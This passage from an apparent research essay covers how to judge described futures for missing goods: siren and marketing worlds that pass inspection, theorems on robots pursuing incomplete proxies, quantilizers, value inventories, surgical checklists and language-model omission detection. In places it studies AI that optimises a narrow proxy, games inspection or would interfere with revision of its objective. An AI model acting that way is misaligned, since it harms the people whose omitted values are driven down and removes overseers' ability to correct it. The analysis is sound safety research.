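2. The team adds a table of figures for health, safety and cheerfulness, and discards any settlement with a poor figure. The winner is now the settlement that reads best among those with good figures, however they achieved them.
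3. Somebody thinks of friendship and adds an automatic check that every settler can name three friends. This removes the settlements where people can name nobody. Among the rest, real friendships give a settlement no advantage over one whose inhabitants have memorised three names.
4. A person spends an afternoon inspecting each remaining settlement. The winner now has good figures, three names per settler and a delightful afternoon for visitors.

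Each check excludes some bad settlements, and a check that measured friendship perfectly would solve the problem for friendship. But every check the team uses becomes part of the standard for winning, so the team has no independent test left for the winner. It could hold one check back until the end, but if the winner failed and the team searched again until something passed, that check would become part of the standard too.

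The proposed remedy is to search less hard. Suppose one possible world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. Anyone who ranks all possible worlds will choose a siren or marketing world, because these rank highest wherever they are present. A random sample of 10^102 worlds would contain about a hundred acceptable ones and almost certainly no siren or marketing worlds. *Satisficing*, or taking the first world that passes inspection instead of looking for the best, would be safer still, with only one chance in 10^20 of choosing a siren or marketing world. The figures are invented, and the remedy depends on acceptable worlds being far more common than deceptive ones.

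A more practical version limits the choice to a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no questions give 2^25 (about 33.5 million) futures, which is probably too few to include a marketing world. This holds only if none of the questions is whether to switch on an AI that itself tries to pass inspection.

Critics objected that relaxing a search doesn't by itself bring in the other goods. A settlement chosen at random from those with adequate health and cheerfulness is likely to have friendship only if most such settlements do. A hard search also doesn't necessarily make other goods scarcer than average. Suppose a world's apparent quality is the sum of its real quality and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. The best-looking of 1,000 worlds will then have a real quality about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Only half of its apparent superiority is real, but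 that is enough to make the search worth doing.

The critics seem right that the remedy needs a further assumption about the pool of candidates. People would have shaped all 33.5 million futures, and people tend to include their friends, so the futures are not a random sample of the ways matter could be arranged. The case against hard searching also depends on an assumption, that making a future look good uses up something it needs to be good.

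### A theorem about goods left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models that second assumption mathematically. A human cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. The human can change the world only through a robot. The robot's objective, or *proxy*, covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, as a written rubric might. Every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources, which restricts the possible states of the world. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot keeps increasing the proxy's value as far as resources allow.

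Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Suppose each settler has ten free hours a day to divide between health and friends, and the robot's objective includes only health.

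| Hours on health | Hours with friends | Value if the goods multiply | Value if they average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 5 |

Friendship falls toward zero however the goods combine, but this only matters if overall value is the product of the goods. If it is their average, each hour of health makes up for a lost hour of friendship. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their first theorem does not show that anything bad has happened.

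The second theorem identifies when the robot is sure to do harm. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a *compact* set, meaning roughly that the set is bounded and includes its own boundary. In other words, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The robot will then eventually drive utility down to u or below, for any u, any choice of J attributes and any continuous proxy that increases with them, provided that an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. When the compactness condition fails, there is no such guarantee. The multiplying settlement meets this condition if hours and value are both measured on logarithmic scales, on which zero is infinitely far down. The averaging settlement does not, because health can make up for any loss of friendship.

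The table also shows why trouble might go unnoticed at first. As health rises from four hours to five, the settlement's value also rises, and it falls only later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Whichever two of these the proxy includes, total utility first rises and eventually falls below where it started.

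The theorem does not prove the fourth premise, because it assumes that goods always compete, so that reducing an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. If settlers stay healthy partly because their friends look after them, a robot that cared only about health would have a reason to leave their friendships alone. The model excludes this possibility. It also assumes that the robot pushes its objective to the limit and that the objective never changes.

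Each of the proposed remedies relaxes one of these assumptions.

- The robot could hold every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain by a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.
- The human could revise the proxy at regular intervals, always including the attributes where extra resources would do the most good. When settlers spend seven hours on health and three with friends, another hour with friends would add 7 to the product and another hour on health only 3, so the proxy should switch to friendship.
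- The human could combine the two methods. In the model, this leads to the best possible state.

Regular revision needs several safeguards. The robot must not waste resources. If it did, it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. It must also change the world slowly enough for the human to react, and must not interfere with the revisions.

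These remedies would help someone supervising a gradual change more than someone approving a finished future. A Last Judge who gives a single yes or no cannot revise anything. In the model, the human also sees every attribute and knows how much each one matters, and is limited only in how many can go into the proxy. But the engineer who approved the friendless settlement would not have switched the proxy to friendship, because he wasn't thinking about friendship.

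### How much an objective would have to contain

An objective can also mention every good and still combine them wrongly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this broader problem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider a fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions, and ask how much information about its designer's preferences it must contain before a highly capable AI can pursue it safely.

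They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. An untrained robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary objective may rearrange the whole world. A result is catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set somewhere between these two outcomes, so on this definition the danger comes from competence.

The theorem gives a minimum amount of information:

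bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value that an arbitrary objective would yield, and it grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. (Formally, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins whose chances of heads are the threshold and a figure slightly above that value.) D is divided by p because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to identify a great many to include one that the agent can reach.

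Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for an AI that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the objective might need millions or billions of outcomes. The total depends heavily on such guesses. With a threshold of 0.5, a figure of 0.001 for an arbitrary objective and a p of one in a billion, the formula requires about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small for a modern training set. The requirement becomes impractically large only if safe outcomes are far rarer than this.

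The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Grace's argument about faces depends on the opposite, since a generator can produce new faces only because they resemble those it has seen. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to an AI that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between them, and argue that the objective might still have to cover millions or billions of groups. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work, so the theorem can't yet settle whether learning from examples would supply the missing goods.

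Another of their results supports limited searching. Suppose the AI is penalised for departing from the harmless behaviour of an agent that knows nothing. Under a mild condition, some combination of objective and penalty strength lets the AI do better than this baseline, however little information the objective may contain. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". It guarantees that a suitable combination exists, but not that anyone can find it or that the gain will be large. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour during later training, or stop the training early.

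Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers", which Marklund and colleagues cite, are another way to limit a search. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few per cent of the options in an ordinary pool. If it picks from the best 1 per cent, any kind of future is at most a hundred times as common among the options it might pick as in the whole pool. Suppose one in ten thousand of the settlements people would ordinarily establish has no friendships. Then at most 1 per cent of the settlements the AI might pick will be friendless, even if nobody mentions friendship. But if one ordinary settlement in a hundred is friendless, every settlement in the best 1 per cent could be friendless.

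## Checklists and value inventories: how they are made and what they catch

A description may not reveal that a good is missing, so an evaluator has to ask about it, and they can only ask about goods they have in mind. A *value inventory* can help. It is a list of dimensions of value that somebody draws up in advance and uses to question a description. The engineer who approved the friendless settlement already believed that friendship matters, so a single line reading "friendship" would have been enough for him, though it is less clear that he could have written that line himself.

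### Recalling and recognising

People recognise far more of their own aims than they can recall. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies with business students. Each student first listed their objectives, meaning everything they wanted from their choice of an MBA programme or a summer internship. They then read a master list of about thirty possible objectives, such as "availability of electives", ticked all those that mattered to them, and matched the ticked ones to their own lists. A ticked objective without a match was one the student cared about but had failed to name.

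| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Named unaided | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, already chosen | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive MBA programme, already chosen | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship, still to choose | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The paper's abstract puts the omissions at nearly half, but in all three studies the average was slightly over half.

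The students had overlooked objectives that were important to them. In the first study, they ranked their ten most important objectives and had failed to name an average of four. Seventy-one per cent had missed at least one of their top five. Students might have ranked their own ideas higher out of pride, so in the second study they did the ranking a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ideas were theirs. This time 35 per cent had missed the objective they ranked first, compared with 10 per cent in the first study. In the third study, students rated the importance of objectives from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to those they had named and 6.8 to those they had only recognised.

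The students in the third study were choosing an internship at the time. They had a week to think, a reminder halfway through, and encouragement to consult other people, but they still left out more than half, so lack of time doesn't explain the omissions.

People may tick almost any respectable aim they are shown, so some of the ticks may reflect what the master list suggested to students rather than what they had wanted all along. Bond and colleagues reply that the students answered anonymously and would hardly have given high ratings to objectives they had ticked only for show. In the third study, the researchers also added a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, to the final ratings, and it scored only 2.9. This shows that students didn't rate everything highly, but they might still have ticked mentoring if it had been on the master list. On the other hand, students were generous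 when matching their own objectives to those on the list. One of them counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for the chance to interact with senior managers.

The paper also describes work with a real company, the disc-drive maker Seagate. In 1995 Keeney, one of the three researchers, began helping Seagate decide what its new software business was for. He spoke to twelve executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and afterwards sent each of them a written list to correct. Together the executives produced 39 specific objectives, which the group agreed represented what the company wanted. On average, each executive had mentioned 14 of the 39 (36 per cent), and only one had mentioned more than half. Agreeing to a finished list in a meeting is weaker evidence than ticking items in private,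 but the executives were well informed and had good reason to be thorough.

### Getting people to name more

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked students why they had missed so many of their own reasons for choosing a poster. About half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in their 2008 data. They sorted the objectives on each master list into four categories, then ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had named in each. In the first study, students had named an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. If they had named the same proportion of relevant objectives in every category, the figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36. But ranking each student's categories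 creates a gap even if the student's thinking isn't narrow. If a student named six of fourteen objectives at random, and the fourteen were split into four categories of three or four each, the fullest category would contain about 2.5 named objectives on average and the emptiest about 0.6, so chance could explain nearly the whole pattern.

Experiments on remedies are more informative. In the first, twenty doctoral students listed what they wanted from a dissertation topic, then tried again with the help of headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". On average, they listed 7.25 objectives at first and added 4.5 on the second try. They later ticked an average of 21.9 objectives as relevant, of which their first lists had covered 9.6 and their additions another 2.9. The experiment had no comparison group, so having a second try may have helped more than the headings did.

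The next experiment, with 158 MBA students, tested headings without a second try. One group had blank lines, one had category headings, and one had four sample objectives "to get you started". The students with headings wrote longer and more detailed lists than those with blank lines (12.7 objectives compared with 9.2), but when they saw the master list, they had missed just as many, 7.9 on average. The students with sample objectives missed the most, 10.8, as the memory research on partial lists would suggest.

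In the third experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for an internship and were then asked for more. Five of the six groups first read a warning that people typically list less than half of their important objectives at the first attempt, and that most can find more with a little extra thought.

| Instruction | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
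| Warning; add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning; add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning; add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning; add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning; add any more, under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning multiplied the number of additions by five. Asking for a specific, ambitious number raised it further. The gain from headings was small enough to be due to chance. The students rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones (7.23 and 7.28), so they weren't padding their lists.

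The students who added anything when asked for nine finished with about twelve objectives, while students in this experiment later ticked an average of 19.6 on the master list. The comparison is rough, because one written objective can match several on the master list, but it suggests that over a third were still missing from the students' own lists. An evaluator who has tried hard alone will probably still need other people's lists.

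### Three ways to make an inventory

Philosophers, psychologists and economists have all drawn up inventories of what people value or ought to have, though not with imaginary futures in mind.

Philosophers mostly compile lists of goods by reflection. The legal philosopher John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), kept asking why people do things until he reached answers that needed no further reason. He arrived at seven basic goods, which are life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness (running one's own life intelligently) and religion (by which he meant concern with the ultimate order of things). He thought everything else people pursue is a way of pursuing one or more of these.

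Martha Nussbaum's list sets out what every government owes its citizens if they are to live with dignity, and she revised it over years of discussion with people from different countries. It contains ten *capabilities*, or real opportunities to do or be something, including bodily health, imagination, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. In her view, a government can't make up for a lack of one capability by supplying more of another, which resembles the multiplicative view. But her list sets a minimum, so a future could satisfy all ten items and still fall far short of what people might hope for. The list also covers only opportunities, so it could miss what is wrong with a future in which people relive one perfect afternoon for ever, since they may be able to play and imagine but never do anything new.

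Amartya Sen, the economist who developed the idea of capabilities, declined to write a definitive list of them. He accepted lists made for a particular purpose, and helped to create the United Nations' Human Development Index, which covers only length of life, education and income, but he opposed a single fixed list that theorists settle in advance. He thought public discussion should decide what goes on a list and how much each item counts, and that people can learn from that discussion that they had left something out. An evaluator's inventory should therefore leave room for additions, although a society can't discuss a good that nobody in it has thought of.

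In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz derived ten values from the idea that human values must serve bodily needs, cooperation and group survival: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He tested the list by asking people in many countries to rate several dozen more specific items as guiding principles in their lives, then checking whether the items belonging to each value clustered together. Researchers in several countries also added items they thought he had missed, and these clustered with the existing ten. This is decent evidence that the list covers what motivates people, but it is a weaker guide to what makes a future good, since people can be strongly motivated by power or conformity without more of either making the world better.

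Economists have built the longest inventories. In 2014 Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot published a list of 136 aspects of wellbeing. They compiled it from survey questions, the work of philosophers and psychologists including Sen and Nussbaum, and discussions among themselves. They broke religion down into fifteen aspects that people who aren't religious might also value. In a 2015 summary for the World Economic Forum, they wrote that nobody really knows what the full list would contain.

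More than 4,600 Americans then chose between pairs of options, where one might bring better health over the next four years and the other more freedom. Their choices show how much weight people give to a small increase in each aspect. Health came third among the 108 aspects that the study ranked for both personal and political choices, and social status had a negative weight.

The four inventories cover the three goods from *Value is Fragile* as follows.

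| Inventory | Method | Length | Novelty | Agency | Conscious experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnis | Reflection | 7 | Not listed; knowledge and play come close | Practical reasonableness | Assumed |
| Nussbaum | Reflection and discussion | 10 | Not listed; imagination and play come close | Practical reason; control over one's environment | Assumed |
| Schwartz | Theory and surveys | 10 | Stimulation | Self-direction | Assumed |
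| Benjamin and colleagues, 2014 | Compilation and surveys | 136 | New things and adventure; freedom from boredom; discovery | Freedom to choose; ability to influence things | Assumed |

Every list includes agency. The longest also has an item close to contact with reality: freedom from being lied to, deceived or betrayed. It ranked 23rd for personal choices and 5th when people imagined voting on a national policy. This item would help an evaluator ask about people who have forgotten that they are in a tank. Other items would not, because they concern feelings, and someone in a tank can have an excellent "sense of control over your life".

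None of the four lists has an item for whether anyone feels anything. They all include goods that require feeling, such as Finnis's aesthetic experience and Schwartz's hedonism, so an evaluator who took one of these terms literally enough might think to check for it. But if the colonists visited galleries and wrote enthusiastic reviews, the evaluator would probably tick aesthetic experience without considering whether they felt anything.

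#### Why a survey can undervalue a good

Novelty is on the 136-aspect list but ranked very low. "You having new things, adventure, and excitement in your life" came 94th of the 108, and having an interesting life free of boredom came 93rd. An evaluator who kept only the top fifty would lose both.

These rankings measure what people want a little more of, given what they already have. Most respondents presumably had some variety in their lives, so a little more was worth less to them than better health. The 2014 study treats its weights as reliable only for small changes, but an evaluator needs to know what would happen if a good disappeared completely.

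Later work by some of the same economists supports this reading. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) cut a list of more than 2,000 aspects down to 126 and collected over a million choices from 3,358 people online. Respondents first rated how much of an aspect they had, on a scale from 0 to 100, and then chose between changes of one to eight points. For many aspects, people with the lowest ratings valued an extra point most. In the main estimates, which use 896 of the respondents, a point of "Your children's health" was worth about 67 times as much as a point of an average aspect, while a point of life satisfaction was worth only about twice as much as the average.

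The way Benjamin and colleagues shortened the long list could also hide a universal good. For part of the survey, they selected aspects using a statistical test of how much each one explained beyond those already chosen. A good that every respondent has to the same degree explains no differences between them, so it would fail such a test however much it mattered. Consciousness could be missed this way, because every respondent had it. Surveys are best at finding goods that some people have and others lack, and people already tend to notice those goods in ordinary life for the same reason.

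### Estimating what is missing

Comparing lists made independently can sometimes give an estimate of how many items they all miss. Suppose Ann lists 20 goods and Ben, working separately, lists 15, with ten goods on both lists. Ann named ten of Ben's 15, or two thirds. If her 20 goods are also two thirds of all goods, the total is 30. Together they named 25, so about five are missing from both lists.

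Ecologists reason this way about animals that they catch, mark and catch again. In the 1980s the statistician Anne Chao devised a version for many samples, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and software engineers can use it to estimate how many defects a team of reviewers has missed. It needs only two counts. Let f₁ be the number of items that appear on exactly one list and f₂ the number that appear on exactly two. Then

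unseen items ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂), approximately.

If twelve goods were each named by only one person and nine by exactly two, there are at least 12² / (2 × 9) = 8 goods that nobody named. The idea is that the next list will probably contain new goods if many have turned up only once, but will mostly repeat earlier lists if nearly all have turned up several times.

The formula gives a minimum because some goods are harder to think of than others. Suppose there are m lists and each person names a given good with probability p, independently of the others. The expected values of the three quantities are sums over all goods:

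- goods on no list: the sum of (1 − p)^m
- goods on one list, divided by m: the sum of p(1 − p)^(m−1)
- goods on two lists, divided by m(m − 1)/2: the sum of p²(1 − p)^(m−2)

For each good, the middle term squared equals the first term times the third. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that the middle *sum* squared is no larger than the product of the other two sums. Rearranging this gives the formula, with an extra factor of (m − 1)/m that is close to 1 when there are many lists. With twelve lists, it lowers the estimate from 8 to 7.3. The two sides are equal only if every good is equally easy to name, and otherwise the true number is higher.

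In the Seagate interviews, three of the 39 objectives came from only one executive and seven from exactly two, so the formula gives 3² / (2 × 7), or about 0.6. This is a strong argument for pooling lists, because each executive named only about a third of the objectives, yet the pooled list seems to contain nearly everything that people in their position would name.

Such a list also depends heavily on who is in the room. Three objectives were each mentioned by only one executive, and one of these, being a good corporate citizen, was the only objective on the list that concerned society. If the executive who mentioned it had been away, the company's statement of its objectives might have left out society altogether.

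The estimate fails when everyone shares a blind spot. Suppose each of twelve people has a 40 per cent chance of naming each of thirty goods, and no chance of naming five others. The twelve lists will almost certainly cover all thirty, most of them several times over, and the formula will give a lower bound close to 0. That bound is true but useless, because five goods are still missing. A good that nobody could have named adds nothing to either count, so the lists look the same whether there are five such goods or none.

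Copying causes a similar problem. Nussbaum's list and the list of 136 aspects overlap, but the economists had read Nussbaum, so the overlap is weak evidence that either list is complete. Even without copying, all four inventories would take consciousness for granted, because every author and respondent was a conscious human writing about conscious humans. An evaluator who counted overlaps would see their agreement on agency, friendship and enjoyment as a sign that little was missing.

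Adding more lists helps only if they come from people or other sources with different blind spots. Someone who has spent years visiting lonely old people helps a team of engineers more than another engineer would. Researchers have also extracted inventories of values from AI systems, but these systems learned from what people wrote and may share their assumptions. Another approach is to examine what each item on the list requires. "Aesthetic experience" requires someone to have the experience, and "friendship" requires two people. If the evaluator adds these requirements to the list as separate items, conscious experience appears on it even though nobody named it.

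### What a list costs

A list changes its readers' idea of what matters. The full list in the 2003 car experiment helped because the omitted features it named did matter. But anything missing from both the list and the description will get even less attention than before. In the 2010 experiment, for example, students who had read four sample objectives overlooked more of their own aims. A published inventory is a much longer set of examples, so Bond and colleagues advise people to make their own list before consulting one.

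Long lists also make bad scoring sheets. If an evaluator scores a future on 136 aspects and takes the average, a total absence of one of them lowers the result by less than one percentage point. Multiplying the scores would be no better, since with that many factors even an excellent future comes out close to 0. The average also counts overlapping aspects more than once. The 136 aspects include how satisfied people are with their lives, how much they like their lives, how much they enjoy them and how much they appreciate them, so a future of contented people would get credit for much the same thing four times. Benjamin and his colleagues knew this and intended anyone building an index to remove the duplicates first. An evaluator can avoid double counting by using the list only to decide what to ask.

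A third drawback is that people can tick an item without doing what it requires. The best-known evidence on checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity before the first incision and counting the sponges before the patient leaves the room. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on its introduction in eight hospitals, from Seattle to a rural district in Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5 per cent of patients to 0.8 per cent, and major complications fell from 11 per cent to 7 per cent.

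Five years later, David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had adopted checklists after the provincial government began requiring hospitals to report on their use. They compared more than 100,000 operations before the change with a similar number after it. The death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, fell from 0.71 per cent to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and the rate of complications barely changed.

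Neither study settles whether checklists work. The eight hospitals had volunteered and knew researchers were watching, and the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. In Ontario the death rate was already low, which left less room to improve. The studies also differed in how hospitals introduced the list. In the eight hospitals, local teams trained the staff, and observers recorded whether staff carried out basic safety steps, which they did more often once the checklist was in use. In Ontario, hospitals reported using the checklist in well over 90 per cent of operations, but nobody observed how they used it. The surgeon Lucian Leape thought the most likely explanation for the Ontario results was that staff had often ticked the boxes without doing the work.

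A checklist for futures would be easier to tick wrongly than a surgical one. Surgeons know from past disasters why each item is on their list, and a nurse can count the sponges. It is harder to check whether the settlers in an imagined future have friends. An evaluator might accept a statement that every settler can name three friends, but settlers could memorise names without having any friends. There is no agreed test for conscious experience. The evaluator therefore needs to decide in advance what would count as a satisfactory answer to each question, and to be suspicious of answers that would be easy to give even if the good were missing.

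### Questioning a description item by item

These findings suggest a procedure that one person could carry out in an afternoon, or a group in a few days. Most of the work comes before anybody reads the description, because reading it partly shapes the standards they judge it by.

1. *Write your own list first.* Put down everything a future would need in order to be good, without looking at examples.
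2. *Assume that half is missing.* Set yourself the target of doubling the list. If you get stuck, try headings such as what people do all day, whom they spend it with, what they feel, and what they can change.
3. *Pool lists from people who have lived differently.* They should write separately and talk afterwards, as Bond and colleagues recommend for groups, because discussion draws people away from their own ideas. Count the items that appear on one list and on two. A high estimate of unseen items is a reason to ask more people, but a low one doesn't show that the list is complete.
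4. *Compare the result with published inventories,* and add whatever you recognise as your own concern.
5. *Ask what each item takes for granted,* and add that too.
6. *Mark the items whose complete absence would ruin the future.* These need an answer of their own, however well the future does on everything else.
7. *Decide what would count as an answer.* Beside each marked item, write down what you would expect to find if the good were present, and how a future without it might look the same.
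8. *Read the description with the list beside you.* For each item, copy out a sentence that would be false if the good were missing. This is the removal test. If there is no such sentence, write a question for the describer.

Applied to Moorhouse and MacAskill's Common-sense utopia, the last step might produce the following.

| Item | Sentence that rules out its absence | Question for the describer |
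|---|---|---|
| Peace | Collaboration and bargaining have replaced war | None |
| Friendship | None | Whom did an ordinary person have dinner with last week, and would any of them miss her? |
| Novelty | None, for most people | What did she do last year for the first time, and does she remember it? |
| Agency | People are free to do almost anything they want, on one reading of "free" | Who or what shaped her wishes, and could she change them? |
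| Contact with reality | None | If her surroundings were a simulation, how would she find out? |
| Conscious experience | People are "wonderfully happy", if the describer means a feeling | Does it feel like anything to be her, and what is the evidence? |

The questions are about one ordinary person because a general question such as "Is there novelty?" could honestly be answered yes even if only a few thousand scientists encountered anything new. The question about conscious experience comes from step 5, since none of the four inventories contains it. It is also the question the describer is least likely to be able to answer.

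## Can language models say what a description leaves out?

An evaluator with a value inventory still has to compare the description with it and decide which gaps matter. A *language model*, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, could do much of this in seconds. The evaluator would give it the description, ask which goods the future might lack, and then ask the describer about its suggestions.

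Asking what is missing can mean three different tasks, which the friendless settlement illustrates.

- *Comparison:* the model has an earlier draft that mentions friendship and a final version that does not, and has to find the difference.
- *Recall:* the model has only the final version, and has to bring up friendship from its general knowledge of what people need.
- *Discovery:* the settlement lacks a good that nobody has ever put on a list, and the model has to name it.

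Someone judging a description of the future won't have a complete version to compare it with, so they need recall and, if possible, discovery. Researchers have mostly tested comparison because it is easy to score.

### Finding a deletion with the original at hand

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fourteen language models could identify what had been deleted from a document when given both the original and the shortened version, a task a simple program could do perfectly. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to computer code, with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted.

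The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of its listed lines that were actually missing. A model therefore can't do well by copying out the whole poem. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
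| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Additions were much easier to find than deletions. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, which these models use to relate one part of a text to another. For each piece of text, the model computes a "query" and compares it with the "key" of each piece it can draw on. The better the match, the more that piece influences the result. Unlike an inserted line, which has its own keys, a deleted line leaves none in the shortened version for a query to match.

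To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, without reasoning, rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since a marker also reveals how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader. The model can also see the original text, where the deleted line still has keys. Fu and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis.

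The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they might struggle to notice when a description omits just one good. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because a few lines wrongly listed as missing lower F1 more when there are few right answers.

These models are now several generations old, and changing the method can matter more than using a newer model. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* (2026), a leaderboard page, lists a system from May 2026 in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses computer code. It scored 98.6 on poems, 100 on numbers and 44.7 on code changes. These scores are for a validation set, so they are only loosely comparable with the original ones, but they suggest that the models had struggled with poems and numbers because of how they went about the task. The same method won't help with recall, because the program would have no second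 text to compare.

### Omissions in summaries and medical notes

A summary is harder to compare with the original because it uses different words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, then asked people to look for flaws with or without the models' help (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People with help found about 50 per cent more flaws, and were about 50 per cent more likely to find the flaw in summaries that people had written to mislead.

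Many of these flaws were errors, but one example in the paper is an omission. A story about a quiet king who does all the work himself ends by naming him as "Minecraft Steve". The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could classify a summary as flawed with how well they could state the flaw. They found no clear trend of the gap closing as models got larger, so they suspect that even large models contain relevant knowledge that never appears in their criticisms. If so, a model might give the friendless settlement a low rating without mentioning friendship.

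Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied omissions. Some doctors now use AI "scribes" that turn a recorded consultation into a medical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of the scribes' errors. The usual safeguard is a second language model, or *judge*, that checks the note against the transcript and flags problems.

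To test such judges, the researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a carefully checked note and a copy with one flaw. In 298 of the copies a fact was missing, and in the other 202 something was added or altered. Eight versions of a judge scored the notes. They gave the flawed copy the lower score 79 to 94 per cent of the time when something was added or altered, but 50 to 63 per cent of the time when a fact was missing, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

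In practice a judge sees one note and has to decide whether to flag it.

| Method | Notes with a missing fact it flagged | Perfect notes it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Check accuracy, answer yes or no | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Check accuracy and completeness, answer yes or no | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Check both, average eight scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each (several steps) | 24.6% | 2.7% |
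| List the facts, then check each (one long prompt) | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Telling the judge to check for completeness made it stricter but not much better at telling the two kinds of note apart. It improved more when a model listed the facts in the transcript and then decided whether the note contained each one. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to having a list and the rest to requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

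The better of these methods missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. Both failed when the note omitted a fact in one place but still alluded to it in another. A description of the future might similarly use the word "community" for a settlement where nobody has friends.

The comparison warrants some caution. The long prompt allowed reasoning before the answer, while the ordinary judges had to answer immediately. Without that reasoning, the long prompt performed little better than chance. The researchers also chose the rules for flagging notes under the two listing methods after seeing results, and the lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems. But the general pattern held when they ran two of the judges on a model from another family.

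Doctors may not share the weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, in which doctors caught a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same proportion of the planted errors. Doctors know what such a message should contain, so they are more like the camera experts than the ordinary buyers.

An evaluator using a value inventory would also list first and check afterwards. A model can extract the list for a consultation from its transcript, but a future has no transcript, so that list has to come from knowledge of what matters.

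### Recall and discovery

Language models leave things out when they rely on general knowledge. *IatroBench* (2026) tested six models on medical questions and scored harm from omissions separately from harm in what the models wrote. An empty answer scored 4 for omission. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.28 for the worst model. Scores for harm in what the models wrote were lower, below 0.5 for four models and about 0.6 for the other two.

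GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission harm, but 18 of its 125 answers were empty, and the study had planned to exclude empty answers. With those excluded, its omission harm was no longer clearly above the study's threshold of 0.5. The results come from answers the models wrote themselves, so they are a warning about descriptions written by AI. They don't show whether a model asked to criticise somebody else's answer would think of the missing advice.

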